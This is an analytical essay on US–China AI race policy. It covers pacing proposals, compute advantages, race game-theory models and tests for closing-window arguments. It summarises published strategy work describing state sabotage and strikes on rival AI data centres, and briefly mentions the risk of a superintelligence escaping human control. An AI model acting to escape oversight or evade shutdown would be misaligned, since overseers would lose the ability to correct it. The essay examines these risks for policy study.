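A 60-day wait for each new AI model could delay some milestones by more than 60 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. He assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model, which he called generous. He estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. The later milestone presumably slips further because the wait applies again to each new model.

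Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period, which would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up. It also put off one large training run by six weeks while continuing its research. Lifland estimates that this postponement will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. All these numbers are the middle of very wide ranges.

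| Proposal | Time it needs or buys | With an American lead of 4–8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | none yet | costs nothing |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 2–4 weeks | covered |
| 60–90 day wait | 2 months for automated AI research, 3.5–5 for most office work | 2 months covered, 5 covered only if the lead is above the low end |
| Amodei to ChinaTalk | 6 months out of a 24-month lead | would use most or all of the lead |
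| Amodei's September essay | 12–24 months | 4–20 months short |
| Lifland | many years | not covered |

The table assumes that Chinese companies would keep their pace while American ones slowed down. If Chinese companies depend on copying American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would cover a longer American slowdown than it appears to.

Lifland does not expect anyone to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two, so he thinks the United States' lead alone would not provide enough time. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the Americans are serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. His disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how long the safety work will take. The lead might be enough if the work takes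 six months, but even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028 would be too short if it takes ten years.

#### Could compute pay for a slowdown?

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States leads China by only a few months in research but by several years in compute, where its advantage is about nine to one. He therefore thinks the lead in months is the wrong measure, and that the United States could slow its research and still recover.

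He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast once the two had equally good models. The speedup is less than 3.5 times because running more experiments at once does not speed up every part of research. By the same reasoning, the American company could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with about 29 per cent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

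Parrack also considers what would happen if the two countries' models stayed equally good. If China had one unit of compute and spent half of it on research, it would have half a unit left to run its models. If the United States had nine units and spent half a unit on matching that research, it would have 8.5 left, or 17 times as much as China. This assumes that only one American company matches the Chinese research. If four did so separately, the ratio would still be 14.

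He adds that going slower might not even take much longer. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and more careful work might have avoided some of these.

The main weakness of Parrack's argument is that it depends on the United States keeping its advantage in compute. He considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart. In 1945 General Groves was similarly confident in American and British control of uranium, but the Soviet Union found its own. Parrack has better grounds for confidence, because chips are easier to count than undiscovered ore and much harder to make than uranium is to mine. He also warns that the lead is worth little if China can steal the finished models, and he sees a slowdown as a chance to improve security.

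#### A gift to China?

Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China. European governments said that halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had not proposed a halt. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) defended Trump's instincts.

Amodei answers that the United States will stay in front if a slowdown lasts no longer than its lead. That is correct only if the estimate of the lead is accurate and the slowdown ends on time. Estimates in the spring of 2026 ranged from about two months to about eight, so a country that planned a six-month slowdown based on the higher estimate could end up four months behind if the lower one was right. The 14-day wait carries almost no such risk.

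### Would a bid for dominance invite an attack?

All these proposals assume that China would respond to a larger American lead by trying to catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that China might attack instead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI, and Schmidt is the former Google chairman who forecast in 2017 that China would catch up by 2020.

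"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would see a rival's decisive strategic advantage as a threat to its survival and would act before the rival gained it. The state could spy on the rival's AI projects, then secretly sabotage their training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on their data centres or power supplies, and finally bomb them. Data centres are large and hard to protect, so each side could stop the other's projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. It opposes a secret crash programme to build superintelligence, since a rival would probably notice it and might strike.

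The closing-window argument is dangerous for the leader because a rival that sees its own window closing may take preventive action. Bauschard writes that to China, an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window." According to a 2025 report he cites, Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. On this view, the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic wants would be more dangerous than the present one, at least while China still had time to act.

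The comparison with nuclear deterrence has limits. A country can see a missile coming, but it may not be able to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If the software survives elsewhere, sabotage only delays a project, whereas a nuclear attack destroys cities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest inspections, clear warnings about the consequences of each kind of provocation, and data centres built far from cities. These measures would reduce the danger of a mistake, but they require rivals to cooperate on technology they want to hide from each other.

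Delaying a rival could still greatly help a country that is only a few months behind. If China is six months behind, sabotage that delays American companies by six months would erase their lead. The threat of sabotage is therefore strongest when the race is close, although the motive to carry it out increases as the American lead grows.

### Does race talk create the race?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. Developers might neglect safety to go faster, and governments might find it harder to cooperate. In 2026, Hegseth wrote of "the AI arms race" in a passage about making software components easy to replace.

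History partly supports this view. American fears helped create a missile race that the Soviet Union had not yet seriously joined. But Stalin ordered his crash programme for the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, and more tactful American speeches probably would not have stopped him. The effect of race talk depends on what the rival is already doing. If Chinese leaders mainly want AI for factories and hospitals, as Kyle Chan told Congress, American talk of a race for superintelligence could lead them to pursue it too.

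Chinese officials pay attention to such talk. The commerce ministry treated Amodei's September essay as proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reports, although Amodei is a private citizen and the White House rejected his plan. But by then China had lived with American chip controls for almost four years, which must have shaped its view of American intentions more than any essay.

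Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give another reason to doubt that a lead of a few months matters. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. If so, a country that takes years to put AI to use gains little from having a new model six months early. They call for reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

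Hegseth would agree with Kapoor and his colleagues about the bottleneck. His memorandum is mostly about contracts, data and permissions, but he wants to stop these from being obstacles, while they want to make institutions work better. Their argument is weaker where AI needs little help from institutions, as in finding software flaws or in AI companies' own research. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They point to a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

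### What China might accept

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei by calling for cooperation and warning against confrontation and cut-throat competition, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). It also accused him of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

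Chinese experts made more specific objections in Global Times, a state newspaper that chose critics of Amodei for its article. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that an AI company gains when people think its technology will decide the fate of nations. Liu said this makes the company look like "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value and keeps competitors out. The newspaper also quoted American investors and journalists who shared this suspicion.

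Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, pointed to a contradiction in Amodei's plan. Amodei says that pacing AI worldwide will eventually require China's cooperation, yet he wants to restrict China's access to chips to widen the American lead. The two aims are compatible if the United States would lift the controls in return for a verified slowdown, but Amodei has not offered that. In his November essay he described his plan as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

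Not all Chinese discussion has been hostile. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading companies to slow down or pause together, and noted that it came with strict limitations.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States use "the threat of throttling" as a bargaining chip to encourage a mutual deal. The commitment problem arises again here, because China would have to trust the United States not to exploit a larger lead later, and the United States would have to trust China not to use a pause to catch up. A deal that slowed both sides equally would leave China second, while one that let China catch up would eliminate the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work.

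The United States and China have agreed on a much smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, and Amodei welcomed the move. A hotline does not change how far ahead either country is, so this agreement gives little indication of whether they could agree to slow down.

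## How to discount a claim that the window is closing

A government told that its lead is ending usually has to decide how to respond before anyone can check the forecast. Past cases can help somewhat, but less than one might think from a list of famous mistakes.

### What a handful of cases can show

Lists of closing-window claims drawn from public records probably contain too many failures. People remember the missile gap because it turned out not to exist, but they seldom write books about correct warnings that led to sensible precautions. Some successes also stay secret for decades, as the CIA's use of Crypto AG did.

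Some warnings are also hard to evaluate afterward because governments acted on them. If the danger never appears, the outcome doesn't show whether the warning was false or the action worked. NSC 68's warning about 1954 has this problem.

The sample is also small. Americans feared a rival's lead in atomic bombs, bombers, missiles and accurate warheads, and they overestimated the rival all four times. If half of all such fears were justified, four false ones in a row would still occur one time in 16. Three of the four concerned the Soviet Union, so they are not fully independent tests.

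The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended starting a forecast from how similar cases turned out, and only then adjusting for what is special about the present one. Kahneman once belonged to a team that was writing a school textbook and expected to finish in about two years. One member, who had just given that estimate himself, then recalled that some 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years to finish. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting, which the British government has used to correct the budgets of transport projects.

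The procedure suits railways because hundreds have been finished and most went over budget. Closing windows are rarer, and their forecasters have erred in both directions. The Soviet Union built its bomb in as little as a fifth of the time forecasters had allowed, while Eric Schmidt predicted that China would catch up in AI by 2020, allowing too little time by a factor of at least nearly three. This record is a good reason to widen a forecast's range, but not to move the forecast earlier or later. A strategist who hears that a lead will last a year should plan for anything from two or three months to three years.

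Which past case a forecast uses for comparison matters as much as the arithmetic. The Soviet Union took four years to copy the atomic bomb, while OpenAI took about three weeks to match Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws. A forecast for frontier AI might start from either case, depending on whether the rival mainly lacks chips, which take years to make, or methods, which can leak within hours.

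### Putting a number on doubt

In the two-period bargaining model, both sides know that the balance of power will shift. Suppose instead that the declining side's chance of winning will fall by $\Delta$ with probability $q$, and will otherwise stay where it is. Waiting is then worth at most $1+\delta(p-q\Delta-c)$, and fighting now is better only when

$$q\,\delta\Delta > (1-p)+c(1-\delta).$$

With $p=0.8$, $\delta=0.9$, $c=0.3$ and $\Delta=0.4$, the condition is $0.36q>0.23$, so $q$ must exceed about 0.64. A government that fears its chance of winning will drop from 80 to 40 per cent should therefore wait unless it is more than about 64 per cent sure of the drop. If it is 50 per cent sure, waiting can be worth 1.27, compared with 1.22 for fighting.

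Doubt about conversion can be added in the same way. Let $k$ be the chance that a victory lasts, and suppose that a winner whose victory does not last ends up where it would have been had it waited. If the shift is certain, $k$ must exceed 0.80 for war to be better than waiting. If the shift is only 80 per cent likely, $k$ must exceed 0.90, because the more doubt there is about one, the less there can be about the other.

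These thresholds are very sensitive to how long the result of the war matters. In the version with infinitely many periods, the right-hand side shrinks to a tenth, and a 6.4 per cent chance of the shift is enough to justify fighting. Someone who thinks the winner will rule for ever can accept every doubt about the forecast and still want to act. Much of the disagreement about AI also depends on how long the result is expected to last. People who expect the first superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, to settle the world's future for good need very little confidence in the date to favour acting.

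#### Five premises, five probabilities

Closing-window arguments can recommend actions other than war. One example is the claim that the United States must build superintelligence as fast as it can, because it leads China by a few months and the winner will dominate. This claim depends on all five premises of a closing-window argument. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each assumes that the premises above it are true.

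| Premise | Sceptic | Middle | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States is ahead | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| The lead will end at about the stated time | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Superintelligence would make the advantage last | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Slowing down or bargaining would leave the United States worse off | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Racing will not shorten the lead or provoke something worse | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
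| **All five** | **0.2%** | **4.3%** | **27%** |

Even the believer, who thinks every premise more likely than not, ends up with about one chance in four. The sceptic's estimate is more than a hundred times smaller. Conversion accounts for more of that difference than any other premise, since the two disagree about it by a factor of six. They hardly disagree about who is ahead, the question most news articles on the subject discuss.

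A common objection is that multiplying understates the total when premises tend to be true together. This is correct if people estimate each premise in the table on its own. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI will soon speed up its own development dramatically. If it does, the chance of conversion is 75 per cent and the chance that waiting does harm is 80 per cent. If it does not, those chances are 15 and 40 per cent. The averages are still 30 and 50 per cent, as in the middle column, but the total rises from 4.3 to 5.6 per cent.

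The same speed-up would also make racing more dangerous, because China would have more reason to attack and researchers would have less time to make the AI safe. If the probability that racing is harmless is 30 per cent in a speed-up and 70 per cent otherwise, the average is still 60 per cent, but the total falls to 3.6 per cent. Correlation can therefore lower the total as well as raise it, but it can never raise it above the probability of the least likely premise, which is 30 per cent in the middle column.

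Another fault of multiplication is that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. The case for waiting also depends on several things going well, so it should be discounted in the same way. The 4.3 per cent is only the chance that this argument succeeds, and there may be other reasons to adopt the measure it recommends.

Whether to act on a low total also depends on how much harm a measure would prevent and what it would cost. At 4.3 per cent, a measure is worth taking if the harm it would prevent is more than 23 times its cost. The believer would require a factor of about 4, and the sceptic about 440. Better protection against theft of AI models might meet all three thresholds, while a war would be unlikely to meet any of them.

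### When to wait for evidence

Levy wrote that "preventive war, like any war, is a gamble," and that doing nothing in the face of decline is a gamble too. But waiting has one advantage over acting, because a government can learn something in the meantime and still act afterwards.

Suppose a government is considering an irreversible action that would gain 100 if the window is real and lose 60 if it is not, and the chances are even. Acting now is worth 20 on average. If six months of investigation would settle the question, and acting then would still gain 80, waiting is worth 40, because half the time the government would gain 80 and half the time it would do nothing. Waiting is better unless the delay cuts the gain from 100 to below 40. With a gain of 80, waiting is still slightly better even if the investigation gives the right answer only 72 per cent of the time.

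The value of waiting comes entirely from learning. A government that waits without investigating suffers the drawbacks of delay and gains nothing, which is roughly what happened when Eisenhower suspended the U-2 flights.

Delaying a restriction is sometimes irreversible, because an exporter cannot recall a chip it has sold and a company cannot withdraw model weights it has published. In such cases it makes sense to restrict early, since a government that refuses an export licence this year can grant it next year. But a refusal is only partly reversible, because the Chinese chipmakers that gained customers while American chips were unavailable will keep some of them.

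People who want to slow AI down and people who want to race each say that the other side's choice is the irreversible one. A pause can end, whereas a superintelligence that has escaped control may be impossible to switch off. But if China used the pause to gain a decisive strategic advantage, ending the pause would not help. Which danger is greater depends on the length of the pause. A rival four to eight months behind is unlikely to gain a permanent advantage during a 60-day wait, but it might well gain one in ten years.

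### When racing changes the race

The leader's actions affect how hard its rivals try and how much risk they accept. The discussion so far has left out this effect by treating the lead as something a government observes and then uses.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's $s$, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to every other team, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, so at an enmity of 1, a team values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

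When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 uses its whole lead to reach a safety level of 0.3, which still leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the same team can choose 0.6, twice its lead, because the runner-up no longer gains enough from winning to justify the extra risk.

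Dario Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead is the formula's result for full enmity. Between milder rivals, the leader can slow down by more. The formula also implies that a policy that lengthens the lead can fail to make the leader more careful if it also raises enmity. If chip controls doubled the American lead but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader would be no more careful than before.

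Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Maximum capability $\mu$ | Enmity $e$ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
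| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams can see that they are nearly level, they cut back on safety to get ahead. The danger is greatest when taking risks matters more than skill. If this account is right, publishing accurate estimates of the American and Chinese positions could do harm if they show that the two countries are close.

That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others do. No team can attack another, and no disaster is worse than losing to a hated rival.

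Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption about winning. In their model, a state that is ahead by $k$ after paying for its safety wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-mk}},$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.25, the leader wins 56 per cent of the time if $m$ is 1 and 92 per cent if $m$ is 10. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when the race is highly decisive. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger of learning that they are close. They also describe earlier work by Stafford and others in which a wide gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones.

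Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Two firms that start level do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds $(1-g)$ times the yearly growth in profits from racing. If racing makes profits grow by 50 per cent a year and $g$ is 0.6, the risk has to exceed 20 per cent a year.

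Firms do not always hold back when restraint would leave them both better off. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study when risk is low, and restraint is the only one when risk is high. In between, either can last, so two firms may race because each expects the other to. In their model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, nobody can respond to a rival, so there is no cheating for openness to expose. Companies and governments do respond to one another, which is a good reason to prefer Fudenberg and Koh's newer result. Their model covers firms that care only about profits, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China.

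#### A trap for believers

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the race from its supporters' assumptions. They grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. If so, they argue, China might attack an American project, a danger that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also describe.

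The United States could avoid that danger in three cases. China might not have noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely because it would need enormous data centres. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the Americans would have no lead to use for safety work. Even without a war, an AI that could suddenly overpower every army would be improving so fast that its makers would have very little time to learn to control it. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

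Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country then does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still make restraint the better choice.

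The threshold is low because of the payoffs chosen. A country that holds back alone loses only one point compared with racing, and people who want to race think it would lose far more. If the payoff for holding back alone were −20, the required level of trust would rise from 11 to 72 per cent. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether being in a race is nearly as bad as losing one.

*The Manhattan Trap* also has factual weaknesses. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing too, but they doubt that either country would readily start a war over it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and each country would be attacking a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly racing ahead. Inspections depend on telling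 a superintelligence project from ordinary business, which is hard when companies already train their best commercial models in the largest data centres.

Other modellers get different results by changing what they assume countries want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But in that model a country's security depends only on its own capability and its rival's, with nothing subtracted for a shared disaster, so the result is close to an assumption. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes that disaster, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a country races. Both countries pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. Otherwise they race, and the incentive to race is strongest when they are nearly level. For some parameter values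 the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing, so a comfortable lead does not guarantee that the rival will pause.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such races, in which 338 people played in pairs. Each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Every unsafe move raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. Players took more risks after their opponent had done so, and fewer when they were ahead. If officials behave the same way, telling them they are falling behind could make them reckless. The evidence is weak, however. The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

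### One true window

The best argument against discounting is that a single real window can matter more than hundreds of false ones. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, where treaties barred German forces, and Britain and France did not stop him. Three years later they went to war with a much stronger Germany, in a conflict that killed more than 60 million people. Suppose that using force in 1936 would have killed 100,000 people and prevented that war. Governments could then have responded to 600 such alarms, 599 of them false, with the same number of deaths each time, and the total would not have exceeded the war's death toll.

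British and French leaders had reasons for holding back in 1936. Levy writes that the British expected Germany's gain in power to be temporary. He also cites Scott Silverstone's argument that the British and French feared even a successful attack would divide their own people and leave Europe unstable. They doubted conversion, and nobody can show that a Germany beaten in 1936 would have stayed peaceful. The arithmetic is also weak because it assumes that acting on each false alarm would kill only 100,000 people, whereas Germany's preventive gamble of 1914 led to a world war.

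Katzke and Futerman give a version for AI, although they oppose racing. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. Racing then carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20 per cent for holding back, so the United States should race even though it thinks China will probably never build a superintelligence.

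The answer changes for anyone who thinks human extinction is worse than Chinese dominance. If China were equally likely to lose control, holding back would carry only a 2 per cent chance of a loss of control, a fifth of the risk from racing. High stakes therefore do not always favour action. Rendall and colleagues use them to argue the opposite, that it would be foolish to ignore the danger of losing control even if it is improbable. When either choice could end in catastrophe, a strategist has to ask how much each choice changes the chance of each catastrophe.

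The argument is much stronger for measures that do little harm if the alarm is false. A government can improve its intelligence or guard its laboratories in response to many false alarms, but if it starts a war or cuts safety testing, it may be unable to recover from a single mistake.

### Tests to apply before acting

Officials can demand a better argument without agreeing on any of these probabilities. The forecast should have a date and something to measure, unlike most of the Soviet bomb forecasts Gordin collected. A usable forecast about AI might give a 70 per cent chance that, by the end of 2027, a Chinese model will match the best American model of June 2027 on a fixed set of private tests. Forecasters should also publish their old dates beside each new one, so that everyone can see whether they keep predicting "five years".

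Advocates should then explain how they would turn the lead into something their side lacks today and will still have when the lead is gone. Repaired software is a good answer, but "dominance" is a poor one unless they also give the steps for achieving it. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States build a healthy lead in AI and "cash in" part of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that several steps are missing. The United States would have to get there without provoking a war, then persuade or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and it would have to care enough about safety to use the lead for that purpose. They also think an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

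An independent estimate needs different evidence as well as different authors. Four agencies agreed on mid-1953 as the date for the first Soviet bomb, but they all relied on the same mistaken beliefs about Soviet uranium. Dissent also has to reach the people who decide. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Belfield and Ruhl recall that the Army's and Navy's doubts about the missile gap were dismissed. They also cite a warning by the AI expert Missy Cummings that a country can easily fake progress in AI. Rivals might then spend heavily to match progress that does not exist.

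Emergency measures should expire when the predicted emergency is due to end. If officials say that the next two years are critical, any waiver of safety rules should lapse after two years unless they make a new forecast and explain what happened to the old one. The Pentagon's race "for the foreseeable future" would fail this test because it has no end date. For restrictions aimed at a rival, a compulsory review would work better than a fixed end date, since a rival that knew the date would know how long to hold out.

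It also helps to check who gains from the urgency. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and benefit from policies that favour competition. A motive does not make a claim false, so it is more revealing to check whether the advocates wanted the same measure before they said the window was closing. In 1992, for example, the FBI asked for a ban on encryption it could not break, when it had hardly encountered any.
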